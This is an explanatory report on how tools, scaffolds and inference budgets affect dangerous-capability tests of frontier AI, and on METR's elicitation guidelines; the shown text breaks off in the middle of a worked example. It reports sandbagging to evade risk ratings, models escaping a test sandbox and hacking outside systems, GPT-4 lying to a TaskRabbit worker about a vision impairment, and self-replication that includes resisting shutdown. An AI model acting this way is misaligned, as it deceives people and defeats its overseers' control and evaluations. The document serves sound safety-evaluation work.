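# Tool Access Requirements in Dangerous-Capability Testing of Frontier AI

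## What does it mean to say that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

Dangerous-capability testing measures whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can help someone cause serious harm, or could cause it on its own. Developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models, and government institutes in the UK and the US run these tests. Most of the work concerns biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. If a model scores low, its developer may release it with lighter safeguards.

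A model can do badly on a test because it lacks the ability, or because it has the ability but lacks something needed to use it, such as a way to run code, a biology database or more time. Both failures may look the same in the score, so what a failed test proves depends heavily on the model's tools, meaning anything the model can use to act or to get information.

### From language model to agent

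A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or visit a website. As a harmless example of what tools change, suppose a small program counts the days between two dates and gets the answer wrong whenever 29 February falls in between.

When the model has no tools, the user pastes the code into a chat window and describes the fault, and the model writes a corrected version. The correction may well be right, but the model cannot run the program to check it and has only the code that the user pasted. If the fault is in a second file that the user did not include, the model will probably repair the wrong thing.

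The same model might instead be connected to a command line, the text interface through which programmers run programs and handle files. The model still only produces text, but the software around it, called the scaffold, picks out any commands in that text and carries them out. When the model writes a command to run the program's tests, the scaffold runs them and adds the error message to the text that the model processes next. The message points to the second file. The model issues a command to open it, changes a line, reruns the tests, finds one still failing and tries again. After perhaps a dozen rounds the tests pass. A model can process only so much text at once, so on longer jobs the scaffold also manages memory, for example by shortening old output or keeping a running summary. A model working in a loop of this kind is called an agent.

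The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, are identical in both attempts. A tester who tried only the chat window might have wrongly recorded that the model cannot repair faults spread over two files.

The change was in the model's affordances, which are everything it has to act with in a test or deployment, including tools, permissions, network access, time and computing budget. They include the inference budget, which is the number of tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes), attempts or hours the model may use on a task. The inference budget matters as much as the tools do, because even with a command line, the agent fails to make the repair if it is stopped after two rounds.

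Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, scaffolds, repeated attempts and fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. Under-elicitation occurs when a test result falls below what the model can do because of how the tester ran the test. The cause can be as simple as a scaffold bug that cuts off the end of the instructions, or a refusal on ethical grounds that a little fine-tuning would remove.

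A model may also perform poorly because it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system with "very high risk" hacking abilities that underperforms so that its evaluators class it as "medium risk".

### Thresholds, and who tests against them

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Most frameworks set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. A threshold might be the ability to give a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. The wording varies by developer, but if under-elicitation hides the fact that a model has crossed a threshold,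 the developer will not apply the stronger safeguards.

Developers do most of this testing on their own models. Some also bring in outside evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that measures what agents can do autonomously. Two government bodies also test frontier models, and both have been renamed. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping the abbreviation AISI. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers tied the new name to a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's scope.

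Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change probably follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on 12 October. Older publications use the earlier names for the same body.

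According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre's job includes making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. It also reported that the centre had no permanent leader, that its staff were informally reporting to the White House, and that it had stopped publishing its research. The centre has since released a draft guide to evaluating uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they could manage without it, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

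### Dangerous in whose hands?

Whether a capability is dangerous depends on who has the model. Testers use the term "threat actor" for the person, group or state whose skills, tools and resources they are trying to represent. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's 2026 explainer for the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the image of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is whatever the actor can use to reach it: expertise, money, materials, staff and existing tools. Every actor starts with some rungs, and AI adds more. The same model can therefore make a harm feasible for a well-equipped laboratory while leaving it far out of reach for a novice.

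A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability also needs to specify the harm, as the biology results that Musheno collects show. In one study, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants, testing models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work at the bench. The evidence shows that a model can help considerably with writing the protocol, but not that it helps with carrying out the work, at least for those participants and models.

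In a third result, published in 2026, researchers used AI models trained on genomes to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 viable viruses. The work required experts, fine-tuned models, computational filtering, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A state programme could supply all of these, while a novice could supply almost none.

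### Inability and lack of opportunity

Someone who says that a model "cannot" break into a company's network may mean either of two things. An inability claim is that the model could not do it even with the tools a realistic threat actor would give it. A lack-of-opportunity claim is that the model will not do it because its developer or operator has denied it the tools or access it would need. Testing the model provides evidence about inability, but assessing a lack-of-opportunity claim requires examining who can lift the restriction and how well it would withstand attempts to get around it.

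Balesni and colleagues make much the same distinction in their work on scheming, their term for AI systems that covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. An argument from what they call Harm Inability has to hold "even without any human attempts to prevent" the bad outcome. A developer making this argument therefore cannot rely on a firewall, which is such an attempt. They put arguments that depend on such measures in a separate category. They write about systems acting on their own, but the definition extends easily to misuse by people.

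The distinction matters because a lack-of-opportunity claim can become false without any change to the model. A model that a retailer uses to answer customers' questions, with no network access and no command line, will not break into anything from there. But if the developer also sells direct access to the model, a user can write a scaffold and attach a command line in an afternoon. A thief who copies the weights can go further, running the model on private machines where none of the developer's restrictions apply and fine-tuning it to stop refusing. The developer itself might release a new product six months later in which the same model controls a web browser. In each case, the original claim no longer holds, and the original test results would not show that.

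Sometimes a model gets around the restrictions on its access. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models had escaped their isolated test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. According to CSIS's summary of the company's preliminary account, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the internet and compromised systems belonging to another AI company, Hugging Face. Before this incident, the models' lack of internet access would have seemed a good reason to expect that they would not compromise outside systems.

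Keeping a dangerous tool away from a model can be a good safeguard, but it is not evidence about what the model can do. A developer who relies on this restriction has to defend it for as long as the model is in use.

Cases are harder when almost no one can obtain the missing resource. Musheno notes that a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material. Whether such a model is unable to get someone a bomb or only lacks the opportunity depends on the threat actor, so an inability claim is incomplete unless it names one. The lack of centrifuges can properly count towards an inability claim if the actor is a lone novice with no prospect of obtaining them, but not if the actor is a state that already runs an enrichment plant.

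### From one failed test to a general claim

We can formalize the inference from a failed test to a claim of inability. Let A be a set of affordances, and let p(A) be the probability that the model completes the harmful task with those affordances when someone elicits its best performance. A_test is the set the model had in the test, and A_threat is the collection of all sets the threat actor could supply.

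A failed test is evidence about a single number, p(A_test), and suggests that it is low. The inability claim concerns many numbers: it requires p(A) to be low for every A in A_threat. The step from the one to the other is valid if

p(A) ≤ p(A_test) for every A in A_threat.

A_test must be at least as enabling as any set the threat actor could put together. If it is, the model's low score in the test is an upper bound on its score with every set in A_threat. If even one of those sets is more enabling than A_test, the test doesn't show how well the model would do with it.

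"At least as enabling" is a stricter condition than "with at least as many tools". Suppose the tester provides a command line, a browser and a specialist database, but stops the agent after two hours, while the threat actor has only the command line but can let the agent run for a month. Neither setup is clearly more enabling. The tester then needs another argument, perhaps that the agent had stopped making progress long before the two hours ran out. The comparison also depends on the task, since a database of gene sequences doesn't help an agent break into a network.

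Repeated attempts raise a similar difficulty. If an agent fails all twenty attempts at a break-in, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14% per attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has about a 78% chance of getting in at least once. The measured rate may also be lower than p(A_test) if the tester's prompts were poor or the model was sandbagging.

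Successes are easier to interpret than failures. If a model completes the task with A_test, and the threat actor could assemble A_test, then the model has the capability, even if the test was clumsy. The one caution is that the tester may have given the model help that the actor would never have, such as expert hints.

A_threat grows as better scaffolds and specialist tools become public, so an inability claim that was sound in January may need review by June. Its size also depends on assumptions about security. A developer may leave fine-tuning out of A_threat on the ground that outsiders cannot access the weights. That may be reasonable, but the inability claim then depends on a lack-of-opportunity claim and holds only as long as the weights stay secure.

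Testers cannot meet the condition for some threat actors. Musheno points out that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or military systems, and that testers should not try to reproduce them after the recent containment failures. If the threat actor is a state with such facilities, A_test will fall short of A_threat somewhere, and the tester has to argue that the shortfall would not have changed the result.

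## How much do tools change test results?

Tools can have no measurable effect on a model's test results, or they can turn almost complete failure into almost complete success. Researchers measure the effect by keeping the model fixed and changing the setup around it, but they rarely change the tools alone. A better scaffold usually comes with more steps, more attempts or a better prompt, and these can affect the results more than any tool.

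### A hacking test with and without a debugger

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) presented Meta's suite of security tests for language models, some of which required a model to exploit flaws in small C++ programs. No model did well, and the researchers doubted that models at that stage would disrupt either attack or defence. But the conditions were restrictive. The model received a program's full source code and had to reply with a single string that would break the program. It could not run anything or write out its reasoning before answering.

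Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought this unrealistic, because human researchers find flaws by guessing, testing the guess and trying again. In June 2024 they reran two groups of the tests with a framework called Naptime, which gave the model four tools. The model could look up functions in a code browser, use Python to do calculations and build precise inputs, pause the program in a debugger to see its internal state, and submit its answer for automatic checking through a reporting tool. Each attempt could last up to 16 steps.

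In the buffer overflow tests, the model had to overrun a block of memory so that the program printed a score it could not normally produce. In the memory corruption tests, it had to crash the program. The scores below are averages out of 1.00.

| Test | Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
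| Buffer overflow | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Buffer overflow | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Memory corruption | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Memory corruption | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Memory corruption | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

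GPT-4 Turbo went from near zero to full marks on the buffer overflow tests. The scores understate the change, because every success with the original prompt earned only half marks. Half marks required only an input of roughly the right length, which the GPT models could hit by luck because their answers varied so much. More attempts of that kind would never have produced a full solution.

The memory corruption results are less dramatic, and Project Zero's best-known figure for them is too high. GPT-4 Turbo first scored 0.76 with Naptime after twenty attempts. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the test programs contained a stray check that crashed the program on an unexpected character, so a model could cause a crash without a real exploit. After they removed the check, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55. The table shows the scores after this fix.

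On a single attempt at these corrected tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.22 with the tools and 0.27 without them. After twenty attempts, it scored 0.58 with the tools and 0.32 without them. A tester who allowed only one attempt might have concluded that the debugger didn't help.

The prompt also affected scores. Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model that the program had a vulnerability to exploit, which the original prompt had left out. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on the buffer overflow tests then rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72, a larger gain than it got from all four tools.

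Glazunov and Brand still did not consider the models good vulnerability researchers. Every test contains a bug, and the model has the information it needs to send input to it, whereas much of the real work is deciding where to look.

### Tools, attempts and formatting

Later in 2024, Palisade Research did something similar with InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking puzzles at high-school level. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzle, the solver attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to find a "flag", a hidden string. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported that Palisade's agent solved 81 of 85 puzzles, or 95%, after the team left out 15 that the agent had no fair chance of solving. Earlier teams had reported 29%, 40% and 72%.

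Those teams used different models, so the jump from 29% to 95% doesn't measure how much tools add. Google's Gemini 1.0 scored 29%, while Palisade's best agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o with a second model, o1-preview, to plan. Results for GPT-4o alone give a fairer comparison. With a basic scaffold that allowed ten actions per attempt, it solved 26 of the 85 puzzles with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. With Palisade's improved scaffold, it solved 79 with five attempts.

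The improved scaffold used ReAct, a common design in which the model writes down a thought before each action. It also let the model make a plan, take up to 30 turns, see its full history and use extra hacking software already installed on the machine.

To find out which of these changes mattered, Turtayev and colleagues started with the best agent, which had solved 81 puzzles, and undid one change at a time, keeping five attempts per puzzle. The agent solved 78 puzzles without the extra software, 78 without the planning step, and 77 with ten turns instead of 30. Among the scaffold changes, the largest loss came from turning off a feature that forced the model's replies into a fixed format. The agent then solved 73, so wrongly formatted commands and answers lost it more puzzles than missing software did. Removing one item at a time may understate each item's value, since an agent with a command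 line and five attempts can often find a way around a single obstacle. Testers from the UK, the EU and Australia have since varied agents' tools in a similar way in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

Some of the flags may have been in the models' training data. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven of those puzzles seemed to be easy. Memorised answers would probably have raised GPT-4o's score with both scaffolds, so they are a poor explanation for the rise from 43 to 79.

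### Toolkits that do part of the job

A model using a command line has to work out what to type, but some tools do that work for it. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 40 simulated computer networks of 22 to 50 machines and counted an attack as successful if the agent reached at least one critical machine or piece of data. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks with a command line and a prompt that an expert had helped to write, and in 37 with the Incalmo toolkit.

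With Incalmo, the model picks a high-level step, such as scanning part of the network, and specialised programs turn that step into commands. Other programs keep track of what the agent has found and which machines it controls. In logs from ten of the networks, with five trials on each, models using a plain command line fell short because they followed irrelevant leads, got commands wrong and filled their limited memory with output. They carried out between 1% and 30% of the necessary steps correctly.

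The toolkit contributed so much that it is unclear whether the test measured the model's ability or the toolkit's. Even Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller and weaker model, succeeded in most of the networks with it. For an inability claim, though, it matters more whether the threat actor could get the toolkit. Singer and colleagues published its code, so it is available to anyone able to install it. Anthropic, which took part in the research, cautioned that the results may not carry over to the real world because some of the tools were built with these scenarios in mind and no one was defending the networks.

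How much a tool adds depends largely on the task. Some tasks are impossible without one. A model with no network connection cannot discover which machines are on a network, however much it knows about hacking. For other tasks, a tool only saves effort or prevents mistakes. A model can convert a number to binary in plain text, but Python is faster and doesn't make arithmetic errors.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, most of which a model can at least attempt without help. According to notes on Anthropic's tests in *Humanity's Last Exam*, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% with no tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and a budget of up to 3 million tokens. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up on one. The eight-point gain is useful, but a tester who saw only the lower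 score would not have badly misjudged the model. A tester who saw only Sonnet 4's lower score on the 40 networks would have misjudged its ability there almost completely.

### When a new tool makes things worse

The model may also make mistakes when using any tool it is given. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 professional-level CTF tasks and tried several scaffolds, taking the best of three attempts at each task. The standard scaffold let the model run one command at a time. An alternative gave it a pseudoterminal, a persistent terminal session in which it could use interactive programs.

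With the pseudoterminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 17.5% to 20%, while GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 10%. With web search, Claude also rose to 20% and GPT-4o fell to 15%. The set has only 40 tasks, so Claude's gain of 2.5 points is one task and could easily be chance. GPT-4o's loss with the pseudoterminal seems less likely to be chance, because its score on the intermediate steps of the tasks also fell, from 40.1% to 27.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these tools let a model do more but also complicate its job, and that some models handle this better than others. Smaller models in Project Naptime had the same problem, and often failed to fetch the code, write valid Python, run the program and report the result all in one attempt.

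A scaffold can also discard information that the model needs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) studied bias, flattery and other safety-related behaviour rather than dangerous abilities, but the mechanism would be the same in a capability test. Two of the three scaffolds it tested changed the average score by less than one point. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, sent the parts to separate copies of the model and combined their answers. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so most of the copies did not receive them, and the average score fell by 7.3 points. The effect varied by model. On one test of flattery, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points with this scaffold while Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same questions, so adding the same number of points to every model's score would not have corrected for the fault.

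### Gains measured in training compute

A developer also needs to know how much others might add to a model's capabilities after testing. METR (2024) tried to estimate this with 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing servers, building small websites and researching questions online. The agents had 500,000 tokens per task, and METR ran each task in the smaller task groups three times.

METR first tested successive versions of GPT-4 in the same simple agent, which had only a command line and Python. The version that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version from June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR then tried to improve on the June version's score with better prompts and with tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. In the most elaborate agent, the model proposed eight actions at every step and a second model, trained on human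 ratings, chose among them. These changes raised the score only to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two agents that METR built from popular open-source projects, AutoGPT and LangChain, did noticeably worse than the simple one.

METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has trained a model competently to act as an agent, outsiders will find it hard to add much more. This is somewhat reassuring, but METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and a thief with the weights could do more. METR also did not choose the tasks to test dangerous capabilities. They included two hacking puzzles and only one machine-learning experiment, too few to support conclusions about automated AI research. Biology is a bigger gap because most of the careful comparisons concern hacking and programming, where a computer can check the answer. They provide little evidence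 of how much a sequence database or a protein design program would help someone planning a biological weapon.

Percentage points are also hard to compare between benchmarks. Five points may be a small gain on one test and a huge one on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with an amount of computing C and measure its performance on a benchmark. Add the tool or other enhancement and measure the performance again. Then estimate C′, the amount of computing that would have produced a model able to match the second result without the enhancement. The gain is the ratio of the two:

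compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Toolformer, for example, is a fairly small model, with 6.7 billion parameters (or weights), that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20. Fine-tuning Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much computing as its original training. For WebGPT, a model fine-tuned to use a web browser, the gain was more than 13 on a question-answering benchmark, and the fine-tuning took about 0.01% as much computing as the original training.

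These ratios can mislead readers who apply them to every task. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic, but training with 20 times as much compute improves it at nearly everything. Toolformer's advantage varied even among its own benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results, often comparing different kinds of model, and had little confidence in any single estimate. The measure also fails when a task is impossible without the tool, such as giving today's date, which a model can't learn from any amount of training.

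The cost figures matter more for safety testing because very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, but many can afford a thousandth of the price. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety buffer, in which developers would apply safeguards before a model reached the level they considered dangerous.

### Do newer models depend less on the scaffold?

Developers now train their models to use tools and work through long tasks, so the scaffold may matter less than it did in 2024. Anthropic found some good evidence for this when it compared two of its models on a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. With a command line and standard hacking software, Claude Sonnet 3.5 never scanned the target network. It searched its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped. With Incalmo, a special toolkit, the same model stole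 all 48 database files. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five trials using the command line without Incalmo.

Anthropic published the result in January 2026, and Schneier (2026) quoted it in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* as a sign of how quickly the barriers were falling. Without the toolkit, however, Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress on five of the nine simulated networks Anthropic tried.

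METR (2026) found even less dependence on the scaffold in programming tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines its main measure, the time horizon, as the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that an agent will complete with a given probability. METR normally uses simple, general-purpose scaffolds, but it also tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex because sceptics had argued that such commercial products would give longer time horizons. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code gave Claude Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than the simple scaffold did in 50.7% of the samples. Codex did so for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

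One likely reason is that both products are designed for a person to check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user. METR also found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers for containing extra spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs.

SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-4o's published scores range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The narrower range is weak evidence that scaffolds matter less for stronger models, because it mixes two models and a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to improve. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*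 (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. The same paper cites differences of up to nearly 48 points for a single model on a smaller version of SWE-bench.

Starace (2026) predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, then tested this in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a benchmark of everyday research tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. Starace ran five recent models with three scaffolds, making three attempts at each of 139 questions. On the easier questions, the prediction held for Anthropic's models. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three, 13 for Sonnet 4.6, and 3 for Opus 4.7, the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus had the largest gap, scoring 56% with one scaffold and 84% with another.

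The 28-point gap excludes runs that hit a software fault affecting only Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The worst scaffold also had slightly different tools, so the gap isn't purely due to design. Starace turned off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have made a scaffold with a planning step more valuable than usual. The comparison is cleaner for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 75.2% and 86.0% on the harder questions with two scaffolds that had identical tools. The choice of scaffold never changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by more than about six points.

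Newer models therefore seem to need less help from a scaffold on tasks that are fairly easy for them. On tasks near the limit of their abilities, the scaffold's design can still matter a great deal, and it is hard to predict for which models. Dangerous-capability tests mostly involve such tasks, so testers have good reason to try more than one scaffold.

A model that performs well with a simple scaffold may still need tools. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, passed 29.8% of the tasks on its own in GDP.pdf, a benchmark of 100 requests about real-world PDF documents. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the score rose to 72.7% with an internal scaffold and to 87.6% with Python tools.

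## Where did the requirement come from, and how would a tester meet it?

The requirement to test models with tools grew out of work on the danger that a model might survive and spread on its own. A model in a chat window can do neither, so researchers had to build an agent before they could study the danger.

### From the GPT-4 test to the Seoul commitments

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, is now METR. The team wanted to know whether the model could replicate autonomously, which means acquiring money and computing power, setting up copies of itself and resisting shutdown. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, ARC put the model in a simple loop that ran its code and let it reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running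 on a cloud service and given a little money and an account with a language-model provider, could earn more money, copy itself and become more robust.

The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and installing an open-source language model on a new server. In one exercise, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Evidently, a hired person can serve as a tool that gets a model past an obstacle its software can't.

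ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself. But ARC could not fine-tune the model and did not have the version that OpenAI released, which could process longer texts and sometimes solved problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make "a reliable judgement", but it released the model before ARC had done those tests.

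Later that year, ARC Evals published a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built four agents and gave them 12 tasks related to replication, of which the agents completed only the easiest. When a model refused or a tool malfunctioned, the researchers overrode the refusal or corrected the fault by hand, because neither was much evidence of the model's ability. Even so, they did not treat the results as an upper bound on the risk, and expected fine-tuning to produce much more competent agents.

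The first developer frameworks, published in late 2023, addressed some of the same gaps. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to retesting its models after each fourfold increase in effective training compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI planned to test models fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) notes that Anthropic also adopted a version of the replication threat that put more weight on hacking.

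In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable, and assess whether its models had crossed them. The commitments did not include any requirements for tools, scaffolds or inference budgets, so a company could have met them by testing its models in a chat window.

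### METR's guidelines of March 2024

Two months earlier, METR had released a much more specific proposal. This collection of resources, labelled version 0.1, contained a set of tasks, software for running them, an example protocol for a whole evaluation, and guidelines for elicitation. The protocol covers systems that can carry out harmful tasks from start to finish without waiting for people, including a stolen model working under a thief's direction. METR warned that the protocol would not catch a model that only gives good advice on making a weapon, but expected the elicitation guidelines to be useful for other dangers.

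In the guidelines, METR wanted the final score to reflect what others could plausibly get the model to do, which may be more than it achieves during the test. Thieves could fine-tune a stolen model, and users of a widely released one will try prompts and tools the tester never thought of. METR was also concerned that a developer might have trained a model to fail the tests, which is harder to hide if the tester is trying to improve the model's performance.

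No tester can try everything that users, or people who steal the model, might try. As a compromise, METR proposed that the tester do a moderate amount of elicitation, look at why the model still fails, and treat each failure according to how easily someone else could fix it. METR aimed for a procedure that a small team could complete in about a month with a few million dollars.

### Tools, versions and budgets

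The tester starts by fine-tuning the model, at least for following instructions, using tools and working as an agent. The model should then get the best scaffold and tools available. As a minimum, METR listed:

- the ability to reason in writing before acting, known as chain-of-thought reasoning
- a command line, with the output visible to the model
- a way to manage tasks too long for the amount of text it can process at once.

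METR expected developers to have much better agents than this, with more advanced browsing, better use of images and more computing used to choose each action. As a check, the agent should be no worse than earlier models at basics such as using the tools in the right format and making a reasonable attempt at the goal.

The minimum includes no specialist tools. A tester who used only the minimum would have badly underestimated Claude Sonnet 4, which did far better on simulated networks with the Incalmo toolkit than with a command line alone. The instruction to use the best available tools should prevent that, but METR did not explain how to tell which tools are best or how far to search for them.

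If the tester has several fine-tuned versions or scaffolds, the highest-performing one counts. The tester can run several and report the best result, or run only a few and justify the choice, for instance by showing that they did best on a relevant benchmark. This precaution is sensible because scaffolds affect scores unpredictably near the limit of a model's abilities.

Under the example protocol, the tester should also be willing to spend at least twice as much on inference as it would cost to pay a person to do the task. If a task takes an expert eight hours at $50 an hour, the agent gets at least $800. METR conceded that success at 20 times the human cost might still be concerning, but agents in 2024 generally made poor use of very large budgets. Twice the cost of human labour is a low limit for a state with plenty of money.

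The protocol also covers repeated runs, since the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. For example, a developer may need to be 95% confident that its model is below a capability threshold. If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold after one run of each task, the developer must either run every task again, with a statistical correction for checking the results more than once, or treat the model as over the threshold.

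### Separate tasks for development and testing

If a team keeps adjusting its agent to the tasks used to score it, the agent may end up good at little else. METR therefore divided the tasks into a development set, on which the tester improves the agent, and a test set, on which the tester measures it. METR offered the public part of its task collection for development and the private part for testing, and thought most teams would need to write more development tasks.

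On the development set, the tester runs the agent, finds the most important causes of failure, tries to fix them and runs the agent again. The tester can stop after dealing with all the easily fixable faults and addressing every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, addressing the five biggest causes is enough. For some failures, a good-faith attempt at a fix counts as addressing the cause.

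The agent then attempts the test set. If it scores much lower there than on the development tasks, the tester may have fitted it too closely to those tasks, in which case METR suggests also trying a less specialised agent.

### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

Each remaining failure on the test set falls into one of three categories.

| Type | Meaning | Examples | Treatment on the test set |
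|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A fault unrelated to ability, with an easy fix that would work for nearly all tasks | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or waits for approval from a user who doesn't exist | Fix the fault and rerun the task, correct it by hand and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | A limitation with no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or can't use information from earlier in the task | Leave it as a failure, after a good-faith attempt to reduce such failures on the development set |
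| Tradeoff | A fault that is easy to fix for one task, though the fix may cause problems in others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and count any that remain as real |

METR suggested identifying spurious behavioural failures by asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct them. Such failures also tend to recur in the same direction. Training can probably correct a model that always underestimates the difficulty of a task, for example. If its estimates are too high as often as too low, the failure is more likely to be real.

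The name "real" is slightly misleading, because METR included failures caused by a crude scaffold or missing tools when better ones would take a lot of work to build or find. A hacking agent's failure could count as "real" if it lacked a specialised toolkit. The tester would count that failure against the model, even though a threat actor who had a good programmer or found the toolkit online might be able to fix the problem.

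### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs an agent once on each of ten tasks. METR's protocol sorts tasks into levels from 0 to 6 by the time they take a human expert, and this set has two tasks at each of the first five levels:

- level 0, 1 to 4 minutes: the agent completes both
- level 1, 4 to 15 minutes: it completes one and fails one because its browser misreads pages
- level 2, 15 minutes to an hour: it completes one and fails one because of the browser again
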